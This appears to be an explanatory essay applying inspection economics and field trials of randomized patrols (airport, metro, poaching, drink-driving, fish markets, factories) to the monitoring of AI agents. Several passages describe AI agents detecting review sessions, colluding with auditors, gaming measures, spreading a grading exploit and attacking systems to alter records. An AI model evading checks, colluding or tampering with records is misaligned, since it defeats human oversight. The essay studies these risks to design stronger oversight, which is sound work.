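Concentrating checks on one site can deter fewer agents than spreading them. Suppose that half of the agents at each of two sites stop violating once the checking rate reaches 10%, and the other half only once it reaches 30%. Checking both sites at 10% deters half of all agents, while checking one site at 20% deters only a quarter. Concentrating helps when a low checking rate deters almost no one and a somewhat higher rate deters many. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the best plan never needs more than two groups with different checking rates.

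Crackdowns also let the overseer measure deterrence. Because the groups are arbitrary, any difference in their behaviour is probably due to the checks. In the example, a 51st check would move one person into the checked group and reduce the expected crime rate from 25% to 24.5%.

Eeckhout and colleagues applied this method to police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, who announced some speed checks in advance and rotated them between roads fairly mechanically. The data covered 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets from 2000 to 2003. The researchers compared announced checks with unannounced ones and estimated that the lives saved by slightly more enforcement would be worth about as much as the enforcement cost.

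The theory assumes that people cannot easily switch groups. An agent that could work at either of the two sites would commit its violations at the unchecked one, so the crackdown would deter nobody. A crackdown therefore suits separate agents that each stay with their own work. It is a poor choice against a single agent with a budget for detected harm, because harm at an unchecked site doesn't count against the budget and so has no limit.

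The overseer also learns nothing about a group it never checks. But with an average rate of 10%, checking the second site at even 1% would reduce the first site's rate to 19%, below the threshold. The overseer would need an average of 10.5% to deter violations at one site and still measure them at the other.

### When to announce what the checks will cover

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding as a metaphor for school exams and examines when students should know what an exam will cover. The answer depends partly on how hard students find learning.

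For example, suppose an exam covers two topics out of ten, and knowing a tested topic is worth 10 units of effort to a student. If the topics are secret, each has a 20% chance of appearing, so learning one is worth 2 units on average. A student who needs 1 unit of effort to learn a topic learns all ten, while one who needs 3 learns none. If the examiner announces the topics, each of the two is worth 10 units, so both students learn only those two. This is more than the second student would have learned otherwise, but less than the first would have.

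Similarly, an overseer should keep the times and places of checks secret if the average checking rate is high enough to deter violations everywhere. If it isn't, and agents cannot move, naming the places at least deters violations there. Either way, the overseer should announce the rate, because agents cannot respond to a commitment they don't know about. The EPA's published calendar revealed the sampling days as well as the rate.

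### Checking past offenders more often

Firms often comply with regulations even when inspections are rare and fines are small. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed that they do so because the regulator sorts firms by their record, inspects those in a "target" group more often and penalizes them more heavily. A firm caught violating moves into the target group and can leave by complying.

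Suppose a violation gains an agent 4 a day and the overseer can impose a penalty of at most 10. If the overseer checks 20% of all jobs, the average penalty is 2, and every agent violates. The overseer could instead use two groups:

- Agents with a good record face a 10% chance of a check each day. The only consequence of a detected violation is a move to the target group.
- Agents in the target group face a 30% chance of a check and a penalty of 10. One in three clean checks returns them to the first group.

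In the target group the average penalty is 3, so a violation on any single day still leaves the agent better off that day. But an agent that always violates there never leaves the group, and gains an average of 1 a day. An agent that complies there until it is released, then violates again in the first group, spends half its time in each group and gains an average of 2 a day, so it does better to comply in the target group. The overseer still checks 20% of jobs on average, but violations fall by half.

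Sending checks to the places with the most past violations failed in the three-job example because the agent moved elsewhere. Harrington's scheme instead bases checks on the agent's own record, which stays with the agent when it moves, so the agent can escape the checks only by losing that record.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, so a penalized model may return as a slightly different version with a clean record. One answer is to start every new agent in the target group, so that a restart gives it no advantage. Another is to attach the record to the organization that runs the agent.

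The agent must also take its future into account. Su (2026) argues in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that a consequence acts as an incentive only if it affects what the agent can do or gain when it chooses how to act. In 240 runs with two language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on whether the models completed tasks. In a separate simulation, making an agent's resources and authority depend on verified performance reduced the rate at which it gamed its measures from 33% to 12%. But the simulated agents were designed to respond to incentives, so the result may not carry over to real models.

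### Draw the check after the act is final

An announced rate deters violations only if the agent cannot tell which acts the overseer will check. Suppose the overseer checks 5 of the 100 jobs in C, and the agent learns which 5 before it starts. It does those jobs properly and takes shortcuts in the other 95, so the overseer finds no shortcuts. Inverse weighting doesn't help, because zero detections multiplied by 20 is still zero, and the checked jobs show only how the agent behaves when it expects a check.

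In von Stengel's model, the random draw that decides whether to inspect takes place while the inspected party is making its choice. In practice it is safer to draw from finished jobs that the agent can no longer change. If the check is supposed to block harm, the overseer can hold each finished action in a queue, make the draw and release the actions that pass. That way the agent commits before it learns whether it will be checked, and the overseer can still stop the action before it does harm.

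An agent can also learn to recognize sessions selected for review from less obvious signs, such as slower responses when a reviewer is connected or more detailed logging. The overseer can test for this by training a simple program to predict, from what the agent sees, which jobs will be checked. If the program does better than chance, the agent might also be able to predict the checks.

### More violations than the overseer can handle

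With many agents, one agent's violations can make another's less likely to be detected. This happens when the overseer can check only some of the suspicious cases and violations add to their number. Simple random checks don't have this effect. If the overseer checks 75 of 300 jobs at random, every violation has a 25% chance of detection, however many there are.

Suppose 100 agents each gain 4 from a violation and lose 16 if the overseer investigates. Alarms flag every violation, but the overseer can investigate only 10 cases a day.

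| Agents that violate | Chance that each faces an investigation | Average payoff from violating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | −16 |
| 40 | 25% | −1 |
| 50 | 20% | 0 |
| 80 | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2 |

An agent does better to comply when fewer than 50 agents violate, and to violate when more than 50 do. The same agents, penalties and investigators can therefore produce no violations or 100 a day, depending on how many agents violate at the start. A faulty update that briefly made 60 agents misbehave could lead the rest to join in, and the violations might continue after the developer fixed the update.

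Das and colleagues find the same danger in their model of false claims. In their earlier example, people claim the larger payment honestly when the audit rate is above 25%. Suppose there are 100 applicants, 50 of them entitled to the larger payment, and the overseer can make 20 audits. If only those 50 claim it, the audit rate is 40% and applicants can remain honest. But if all 100 claim it, the rate falls to 20% and lying becomes profitable. With 25 audits or fewer, everyone claiming the larger payment is an equilibrium whatever policy the overseer chooses.

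An overseer can prevent this by keeping enough capacity for the worst case, which means more than 20 investigations a day in the example with 100 agents. Announcing an order requires less capacity. If the overseer promises to investigate agents 1 to 10 first, each of them would certainly be caught breaking the rules, so it complies. Agents 11 to 20 can then expect certain investigation too, and the same reasoning applies to the rest of the list. Casheekar and Tangirala's audits of reporting agents also dealt with one group before the next. The promise works only if agents believe it and expect those ahead of them to comply.

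### What agents learn from one another

Agents that don't know the checking rate may estimate it from what happens to their peers. Suppose an agent thinks the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 45%. Its average estimate is 25%, above the 20% threshold, so it complies. If it sees one peer violate without being caught, its estimate falls to 19.7%, and violating now seems worthwhile. After five uncaught violations, the estimate is about 7%.

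The agent will be further misled if it hears only from peers that broke the rules without being caught, perhaps because the overseer shuts down those it catches. Publishing the checking rate, and evidence that the checks happen, gives agents less reason to rely on these observations.

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) cites an experiment in which an exploit for a grading system spread through a hundred agents' shared infrastructure, and some of the agents that did not cheat audited the others. It also cites a study in which research agents given feedback after being caught cheating evaded the next review more often. Telling agents how often checks happen is therefore safer than telling them how a particular check caught them.

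Graber uses a mean-field game to model an incident in which several hundred AI agents joined an attack on outside systems. This kind of game treats a large population as many small players who respond to the group's overall behaviour instead of to particular individuals. Each agent in the model already has a correct answer that it got by improper means, and believes with probability π that a grader will check how it got the answer. Attacking might let the agent alter the record, but it also risks getting the agent shut down, which matters most if the grader would have accepted the answer anyway.

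If an agent could alter its record at rate ψ, and expects to be shut down at rate η while attacking, an attack is worthwhile only when

πψ > (1 − π)η, or π > η / (η + ψ)

When the rates are equal, an agent attacks only if it thinks a check is more than 50% likely. Making the record ten times harder to alter raises this threshold to 91%. The full model adds a term for how much agents value helping the group, which lowers the threshold.

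The more strongly these agents believe they will be checked, the more likely they are to attack, because the attack is an attempt to defeat the check. An overseer should therefore make sure that agents cannot alter the records before announcing checks. In the model, if nobody can alter the records and attacking carries any risk, no agent attacks as long as it is less than certain that it will be checked.

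Most of the agents joined within a day. Graber finds that a series of public discoveries, which made attacking worthwhile for agents with different beliefs, fits the record better than a bank run, where each person's withdrawal gives others more reason to withdraw. In the basic model, more attackers give each remaining agent more reason to wait, because someone is then more likely to soon find a method everyone can use. A handful of coordinating agents made the public discoveries, and the model does not explain how.

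The model also keeps the perceived risk of shutdown constant no matter how many agents attack, so it cannot represent an overseer being overwhelmed. Earlier models of corruption that Graber cites do allow agents to imitate each other. In those models, the number of equilibria rises from one to three as agents influence each other more.

### Agents that work together

Colluding agents can learn the checking rates much faster than one agent could. Ten agents that each commit two violations and share the results know as much as one agent that has committed 20. They can also warn each other. If the overseer checks every agent on the same randomly chosen day, the first one checked can tell the rest to behave, so randomly choosing a separate day for each agent is better.

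Idowu and colleagues examine which remedies for human collusion might work on AI agents. One is leniency for the first member of a group to confess. The European Commission fined truck makers a total of €2.93 billion for fixing prices, but MAN avoided its entire fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

Suppose two agents can commit a violation together, and the overseer checks 10% of the time. Each agent gains 4 if they aren't caught and loses 16 if they are, so each expects a gain of 2 if both stay silent. The overseer could offer immunity and a reward of 3 to the first agent that reports and gives up its gain. Each agent then does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other to stay silent. The reward must stay below 16, or the pair could profit by committing the violation, having one report the other and sharing the proceeds. The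 overseer also has to verify reports, since an agent might invent them.

Idowu and colleagues suggest that platforms could add agents to report collusion. They also describe penalties that limit an agent's tools, communication or partners. In a simulation by other researchers, a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average reduced collusion between learning programs almost to zero.

It can be hard to tell which agent caused a joint outcome, or whether the agents meant to coordinate. Penalizing every sign of coordination would also discourage useful cooperation.

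Agarwal and colleagues note that a solver and its auditor might collude, in which case frequent audits would prevent few violations. Human agencies rotate inspectors to keep them from getting too close to the firms they inspect. Rotating AI auditors would be easy, but two copies of the same model may miss the same violations or go along with the same scheme. The overseer should therefore rotate between different models and have people recheck a random sample of the work the auditors passed.

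## What randomized inspection achieved in the field

Since 2007, airport police, air marshals, the US Coast Guard and wildlife rangers have used security games to plan their patrols. Researchers have judged these systems by measures ranging from simulated payoffs to the number of passengers without a ticket. Very few evaluations measured whether violations fell, which is what an overseer most needs to know. Economists who experimented with inspections came closer, and found that unpredictable checks worked best in some places and the inspectors' own judgement in others.

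### Five systems in use

| System | What it scheduled | Period | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR, Los Angeles airport | Road checkpoints and dog patrols | From 2007, for about ten years | Simulation, police opinion, counts of seizures |
| IRIS, US air marshals | Marshals on international flights | From 2009, still in use in 2020 | Comparison with an expert's schedules |
| PROTECT, US Coast Guard | Port patrols, later ferry escorts | 2011 to 2017 | Patrol patterns, mock attackers |
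| TRUSTS, Los Angeles Metro | Ticket checks on trains and in stations | 21-day trial in 2013 | Passengers caught without a ticket |
| PAWS, wildlife rangers | Patrols aimed at predicted poaching | Field trials, then regular use | Snares found |

At Los Angeles International Airport, ARMOR chose which inbound roads would get a police checkpoint and which of the eight terminals the dog teams would patrol. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, reports that the police had previously alternated their checkpoints, a pattern that a patient observer could learn. In the paper's simulations, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. But the simulations scored both schedules with the same kind of payoffs that ARMOR uses to make its plans, so ARMOR was almost certain to do better. They show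 how much choosing good weights for the random assignments would help if the payoffs were right, but don't test the payoffs themselves.

*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the police also found more guns and drugs after ARMOR arrived. Lecture slides by Milind Tambe, whose group built the systems, list weapons found at checkpoints on six days in January 2009, including 16 handguns and 1,000 rounds of ammunition on one day (*Game Theory and Security*, 2022). There is no comparison airport to show what would have happened without ARMOR, so the rise in seizures could also mean that more people were carrying guns or that officers were searching harder.

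The scheduling problem for IRIS was much larger, since 20 marshals can be assigned to 1,000 flights in about 10⁴¹ ways. In a six-month comparison, IRIS produced better schedules than a human expert, and the Transportation Security Administration found it useful in its own evaluation. Both results concern the schedules rather than their effect on hijackings, because no hijackings occurred.

PROTECT started in Boston in April 2011 and spread to New York, Los Angeles and other ports. In *Game Theory for Security*, Tambe, Jain and colleagues describe how it was evaluated by comparing its patrols with ones people had planned and by having a team play the attackers. Tambe's slides report a 350% improvement in the Coast Guard's expected payoff, but that payoff again comes from a model. Perrault and colleagues cite Coast Guard data showing that patrols became less predictable. The Coast Guard also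 reported more illicit activity in the port with no extra boats, which is encouraging but open to the same doubts as the airport seizures.

A sixth system, GUARDS, was meant to schedule security activities at US airports. In *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, An and Tambe mention a test at one undisclosed airport, with further results still to come.

Much of these agencies' gain came from randomness alone. People are bad at making random schedules, as security officials knew. Someone overseeing software can easily generate random numbers, so beating a human scheduler is an undemanding test. A harder test is to compare carefully weighted checks with checks spread evenly at random. Of these systems, only TRUSTS was tested that way in the field.

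### The $100 million claim

Accounts of this research sometimes credit it with savings of more than $100 million. The likeliest basis is a set of cost-benefit studies by CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California. von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, summarize the results, in 2017 dollars:

| System | Cost | Median estimate of net benefit |
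|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.8 million | $529.8 million |
| PROTECT | $0.7 million | $35.5 million |
| ARMOR | $1.1 million | $29.0 million |

ARMOR and PROTECT together come to $64.5 million, so the $100 million claim depends on IRIS. If the IRIS estimate is right, the total is far more than $100 million. Tambe's slides give about $30 million for ARMOR and $35 million for PROTECT, and describe the benefit of IRIS as larger.

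These benefits, including the $100 million, are modelled estimates rather than savings found in a budget. In the studies, ARMOR's benefit is a cost saving and PROTECT's is a reduction in vulnerability, which an analyst has to convert into dollars. Such a figure can be sensitive to small changes in estimated risk. The US economy lost roughly $150 billion after the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, so reducing the chance of one such attack by about a third of a percentage point, a change too small for flight records to confirm or refute, would be worth $530 million.

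The cost estimates are probably more reliable than the benefit estimates. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019), which applies a method of this kind to ten Coast Guard projects, counts spending from the first basic research through to putting the product into use. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues call estimating benefits the most challenging task and describe the studies as order-of-magnitude analyses. Their reviewers were favourable, but CREATE had also helped to fund the development of the systems, and benefits exceeded costs in all 25 projects selected for study. An overseer could reasonably conclude that the software was cheap and probably worth buying, but shouldn't treat the savings as a measured result.

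### Why quiet years prove so little

Suppose an airport can expect one serious attack every 20 years, and a new patrol system cuts that rate in half. The chance of ten years without an attack rises from 61% to 78%, so ten quiet years are only slightly more likely if the patrols work than if they do nothing. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one attack in 40 years, the airport would need about 120 quiet years.

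Researchers also cannot run a controlled experiment on terrorists. Kraus, who worked on several of the systems, writes in *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) that only TRUSTS was "truly evaluated in the field". Researchers lacked real attackers to test against, and practical constraints on the agencies made it hard to compare two scheduling methods side by side.

Common violations by software agents are much easier to study than attacks on airports, because an overseer can run thousands of copies of an agent in a test environment, plant opportunities to break the rules, and count how often the copies take them. Testing helps less with violations too rare to show up during tests, or with agents that recognize they are being tested.

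### Counting fare evaders in Los Angeles

Fare evasion is a good subject for an experiment because it is common and mostly harmless. Many Los Angeles Metro stations had no barriers, so passengers could board without paying, and officers checked tickets on trains and platforms.

*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, by Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, reports a trial on the 22 stations of the Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day, two officers patrolled for up to two hours, following a schedule on a smartphone. On 11 days the schedule came from a security game, and on the other 10 each step was chosen uniformly at random from the available actions. The officers did not know which kind of schedule they had.

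| Average per 30 minutes | Security game | Uniformly random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Passengers caught without a valid ticket | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Warnings | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Citations | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Share of checked passengers caught | 16.0% | 15.7% |

Officers following the security game's schedule caught about 60% more people in the same time. But the last row, which follows from the first two, shows that passengers checked under the two schedules were about equally likely to lack a ticket. Officers caught more people under the game's schedule because it sent them to busier trains and stations, where they could check more passengers.

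This is a gain for a police department that pays officers by the hour. It may be worth little to an overseer who reviews an AI system's logs, because a reviewer doesn't have to wait between checks. If every check takes the same effort, only a higher catch rate or stronger deterrence would justify the extra modelling.

Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the simplest alternative, posting officers permanently at the most crowded places. Their trial was also too short to measure deterrence. With one patrol of at most two hours a day, riders had little chance to learn either schedule, so the results show how well patrols on each schedule caught riders who were behaving as usual. The researchers proposed a longer trial, perhaps lasting a year, to see how riders respond.

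The difference in captures was statistically significant, but the test treated each half-hour of patrol as independent. Officers who are strict at nine o'clock are probably strict at half past nine too, so the half-hours in 21 days of patrols provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

Two smaller trials on the same metro system are less informative. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown et al., 2014) describes a counter-terrorism exercise with 80 officers at 10 stations. Observers rated security every half-hour on 12 statements, and the game-theoretic schedule scored higher than the human-made schedule on 11 of them. However, the officers followed the human-made schedule first, so practice may explain some of the difference. In a two-day trial against street crime, officers wrote five citations and made two arrests, but there was nothing to compare these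 numbers with.

The crime trial's model assigned many patrols to two high-crime stations and to the neighboring stations, where it predicted offenders would move to avoid the police. Displacement is the right concern, but two days of patrols could not show whether anyone moved.

### Looking for snares

Rangers in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park remove more than a thousand wire snares a year. At one point, 60 rangers covered almost 4,000 square kilometres there. PAWS uses the rangers' patrol records to predict where poachers will set snares next and plans routes to reach them.

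In the first test, rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park went to two areas they seldom visited but the model rated as dangerous. In one month they found three sets of snares, a better result than in 91% of earlier months. They also found an elephant that poachers had killed.

A second test in the same park was more informative because it included areas where the model predicted few snares. For eight months, rangers visited 27 areas that the model rated as high or low risk. They found about ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas. The per-kilometre rate accounts for patrol distance, since rangers who walk farther would find more snares even if the predictions were useless. Six-month trials with 24 areas in each of three parks, one of them in Cambodia, also supported the predictions.

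The visits to low-risk areas also keep rangers from looking only where they found the last snares. If a model sends rangers only to areas it rates as high-risk, it can appear accurate indefinitely even if it misses snares elsewhere.

In Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary, rangers found 101 snares a month in 2018 and 521 a month in 2019, when they were using PAWS. They found 1,000 in March 2021. Removing snares protects animals more directly than making patrols unpredictable does. But the comparison has no control group, and rangers may have walked further in the later years. Snares also stay in place until somebody removes them, so the first good search of an area can collect many months of old ones.

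The counts also don't show that poachers gave up. If PAWS deterred them, rangers should eventually find fewer snares per kilometre walked. The large haul in 2021 fits continued poaching at least as well as deterrence.

PAWS succeeded by predicting where poachers would go. It had time to do this because poachers act repeatedly, often in dangerous country, and cannot study every patrol before each trip. An and Tambe describe rangers drawing up new plans after, for example, a month of reports. An AI system in training might change its behaviour within minutes, so a map of last month's violations could be out of date before anyone used it. A prediction is more likely to stay accurate if it depends on something the agent can't easily change, such as which tools it needs for a dangerous act.

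### Moving the drink-driving checkpoint

An experiment in Rajasthan, India, tested what happens when offenders do have time to learn. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned police stations to checkpoint strategies. Some stations put every checkpoint at the best single location for catching drunk drivers, while others rotated between three locations. The researchers also varied how many nights a week the police set up a checkpoint.

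Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. Accident and death counts are much stronger evidence than a count of drivers caught, because accidents happen whether or not the police are present and drivers can't hide them by taking another road.

The police probably knew the best location, at least on the first night, but that knowledge lost its value as drivers learned to expect a checkpoint there. Rotating checkpoints saved more lives than fixed ones, even though two-thirds of the effort went to places the police considered worse.

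Rotation helps in the three-job example too. When the overseer made all 75 daily checks in the same kind of job every day, the agent could take 213 shortcuts a day under a detected-harm budget. If the overseer instead picks one kind of job at random each day and makes all 75 checks there, every kind has an average inspection rate of 25%, and the agent can take only 40 shortcuts a day. The overseer has to keep the pick secret until the day's jobs are finished.

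This lesson applies even more strongly to software, which would learn faster. A driver who sees a checkpoint in the same place on four separate nights can be fairly sure it is fixed, because the chance of that would be less than 4% if the police were choosing between three locations at random. With one to three checkpoints a week, four sightings take between nine days and a month. An AI agent that does a thousand jobs an hour could collect the same evidence almost at once.

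### Hiding the fish

Chile bans the sale of fresh hake every September to protect the stock while the fish reproduce. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2021), in *Slippery Fish*, varied how often government inspectors visited the street markets where vendors sold it anyway, and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule. They measured illegal sales by sending mystery shoppers who tried to buy hake.

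Predictable visits worked less well, as the Rajasthan experiment would suggest. More surprisingly, frequent visits did too. Vendors who saw many inspectors learned to hide the fish or claim that it was legal frozen stock from before the ban.

This result depended on the mystery shoppers. Inspectors would have reported success when they found no fresh hake on the counter, even though customers could still buy it. In budget terms, the inspectors measured detected harm, and the shoppers came much closer to measuring true harm.

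An inspection makes breaking the rule riskier at the time, but it also teaches offenders how inspections work, which makes later violations safer. In Chile, this second effect was large enough that more visits could do less good than fewer.

This problem is likely to be worse with AI agents, because checks are so easy to run that an overseer may repeat the same one thousands of times, giving an agent trained against it thousands of chances to learn how to pass. Making checks easier to run doesn't help if the agent learns to evade the only kind in use. Overseers can reduce the problem by varying what a check examines as well as when it happens, and by keeping a separate measurement, like the mystery shoppers, that never affects the agent's rewards.

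Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also tested a campaign that told consumers about the ban. It was almost as cost-effective as the inspections, and the Chilean government later expanded it. When customers refuse to buy illegal fish, vendors gain nothing by offering it, even when no inspector is present.

### Where inspectors knew better than a lottery

In the Indian state of Gujarat, random inspections did worse than those the inspectors chose themselves. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator and a sample of 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate for about half the plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

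Inspecting the plants twice as often improved their compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's usual inspections did.

The researchers then built a model to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing plants at random. They estimate that an inspection the regulator assigns at its discretion reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. When the regulator used its discretion, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to pollute most up to ten times a year. The threefold estimate depends on the model because the experiment did not directly compare the two kinds of inspection across the same set of plants.

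Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. But poor information can still be much better than none. If 10 of 100 plants cause nearly all the harm, ten random inspections reach one of them on average, while a regulator that chooses ten plants and is wrong about seven still reaches three.

Random checks can still do more good per dollar if they are cheap enough. If a well-chosen check does three times as much good as a random one, the random check has to cost less than a third as much. That price difference was not possible in Gujarat, where every inspection meant sending someone to a factory. It may be possible with software, if an automated check of a random job costs a few cents and an expert's review of a suspicious one costs fifty dollars. The comparison holds only if the automated check can detect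 the same violations.

### Random inspections that reduced injuries

Random inspections can do a lot of good, even if better-chosen ones would do more. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied workplaces in dangerous industries in California. They matched 409 workplaces that the state's safety regulator had randomly chosen and inspected with 409 that were eligible but not chosen.

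Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at inspected workplaces than at uninspected ones, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The researchers found no sign of lower employment or sales, or of more firms closing. Because this comparison was with no inspection, the results don't show whether a lottery was a good way to choose workplaces. The regulator had also already done some targeting by restricting the lottery to dangerous industries.

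*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), by the same three researchers, addresses that question with data from OSHA, the federal regulator, which had also assigned some inspections at random. It estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of about 9%. The researchers then used machine learning to predict what would have happened if OSHA had chosen differently. Inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries could have more than doubled the number prevented. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries, which is easier, would have done nearly as well. Either rule could have been worth up to $850 million over a decade.

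OSHA never tried those rules, so the gains are estimates, which also assume that employers wouldn't change their behaviour in response. An employer who discovered that reported injuries bring inspectors would have a reason to report fewer. Similarly, a rule that sends reviewers to jobs where an AI agent reports uncertainty could work well at first, but the agent could then learn to sound confident.

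Researchers needed random inspections to show that targeting would be better. If OSHA had visited only the workplaces it considered most dangerous, they would have had no fair comparison for those workplaces and no way to know what an inspection does at others. The random visits in Gujarat served the same purpose. An overseer who plans to rely on judgement or a risk model can use a small random sample to test how good it is.

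### When to choose and when to draw lots

| Setting | What did better | What offenders could change |
|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving in Rajasthan | Rotating locations over the best fixed location | Their route home |
| Fish vendors in Chile | Unpredictable visits over predictable ones | Where they kept the fish and what they said about it |
| Factories in Gujarat | The regulator's choices over a lottery | Mainly equipment and how they ran it |
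| US workplaces | Predicted risk over a lottery (estimated) | Mainly equipment and working practices |
| Poaching in Uganda | Areas with high predicted risk over areas with low predicted risk | Where they set snares, with some delay |

Random inspection worked better than local knowledge when offenders could adapt to the pattern of checks more easily than they could obey the rule. A drunk driver can go around a checkpoint in a few minutes, and a vendor can move a box of fish in seconds. Local knowledge was more useful when inspectors knew something lasting about the offender. A factory with a dirty boiler will still have it days later, and it can't shift its smoke to another site.

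An overseer can combine knowledge with randomization, for example by using what it knows to choose which factory to visit this year and a lottery to choose the day. In Rajasthan, police knowledge helped identify places worth checking, and rotating among them kept drivers from knowing which one to avoid.

Software agents can probably respond to a pattern of checks more easily than any of these offenders, which favours random checks. But agents also have lasting traits that justify checking some model versions or sets of permissions more than others. A model version that often deletes tests tends to keep doing so until the developer retrains it, and an agent without access to customer records cannot leak them. A record of which tasks had violations last week is a weaker reason to target checks, because the agent can behave differently on those tasks tomorrow.

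An inspector in Gujarat could rely on the same impression of a factory for years, but each update to an AI system could make an overseer's old impressions of it wrong. The share of random checks should therefore go up after an update and come down again as evidence about the new version accumulates.

### Schedules that nobody followed

The first patrol schedules for the Los Angeles Metro broke down when officers stopped to help lost travellers, deal with medical emergencies or write citations, and missed the next train on their list. In simulations by Delle Fave and colleagues, a 5% chance of delay at each step raised fare evasion from 11% to 74% if officers abandoned the schedule after an interruption, and to 44% if they then chose what to do next at random. The version the researchers tested in 2013 computed a new plan from wherever the officers were, and evasion in the simulations barely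 rose.

During the trial, delays occurred 18 times with the security game's schedules and 16 times with the random ones. Officers could also change location if they thought they were wasting their time, which they did on 8 of the 10 days with random schedules and never with the security game. These changes gave the random schedules the benefit of the officers' experience, making it harder for the security game to do better in the comparison. They also show that people will readily abandon a random check that seems pointless.

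Airport police could override ARMOR too, by requiring or forbidding a checkpoint at a particular time, sometimes for a good reason such as specific intelligence. Pita and colleagues warn that frequent overrides could completely change the probabilities, and the software displayed an alert when a user forced an unlikely choice or blocked a likely one. The dog teams disliked an early schedule that planned their patrols in great detail, and responded better to one that left them some freedom.

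This failure should be less common when automated monitors do the checking, because software doesn't get bored or have to travel. But it returns when people review the difficult cases. A reviewer with a long queue may skip a tedious log or approve it unread, and the agent may have learned to take shortcuts in the work those logs record. The overseer should compare the checks reviewers completed with the ones they were randomly assigned, and calculate monitoring rates from the completed checks.

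A good algorithm helps only if people are willing to use it. Tambe's group developed a method that could place 15 police checkpoints on a network of 20,000 roads in under 20 minutes, and presented it to India's national police academy. Tambe concluded that the group had not spent enough time working with the police to earn their trust.

### Catching people and letting them go

In the Los Angeles fare trial, about two-thirds of the people caught without a valid ticket got only a warning, whichever schedule the officers used. If passengers lose nothing from a warning, a 15% chance of being checked deters them no better than a 5% chance would if every offender paid the fine.

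A ranger who removes a snare prevents some harm but does even less to deter the poacher, who loses only a piece of wire and may never know who took it. In Gujarat, the regulator tended to save its most costly penalties for the worst polluters, so a plant that was only moderately over the limit had little to fear from an extra visit. This may be another reason doubling the inspections achieved so little.

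Warnings also lose their effect if nothing follows them. Perrault and colleagues describe conservation drones that flash a light to warn poachers that they have been seen. If the drones flash too often with no ranger nearby, poachers learn to ignore the light. The researchers propose signaling whenever a ranger is close, and at other times only with a carefully chosen probability. They have tested this in simulations. An overseer who tells an AI agent that every session is under review, but reviews almost none, faces the same problem.

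Penalties are easier to enforce on software. An overseer can make a failed check automatically block the action, undo it or remove a permission, without an officer who might be lenient or a court case that might take years. But automatic penalties make false alarms more harmful, and during training they give the agent fast, consistent feedback about which violations the checks miss.
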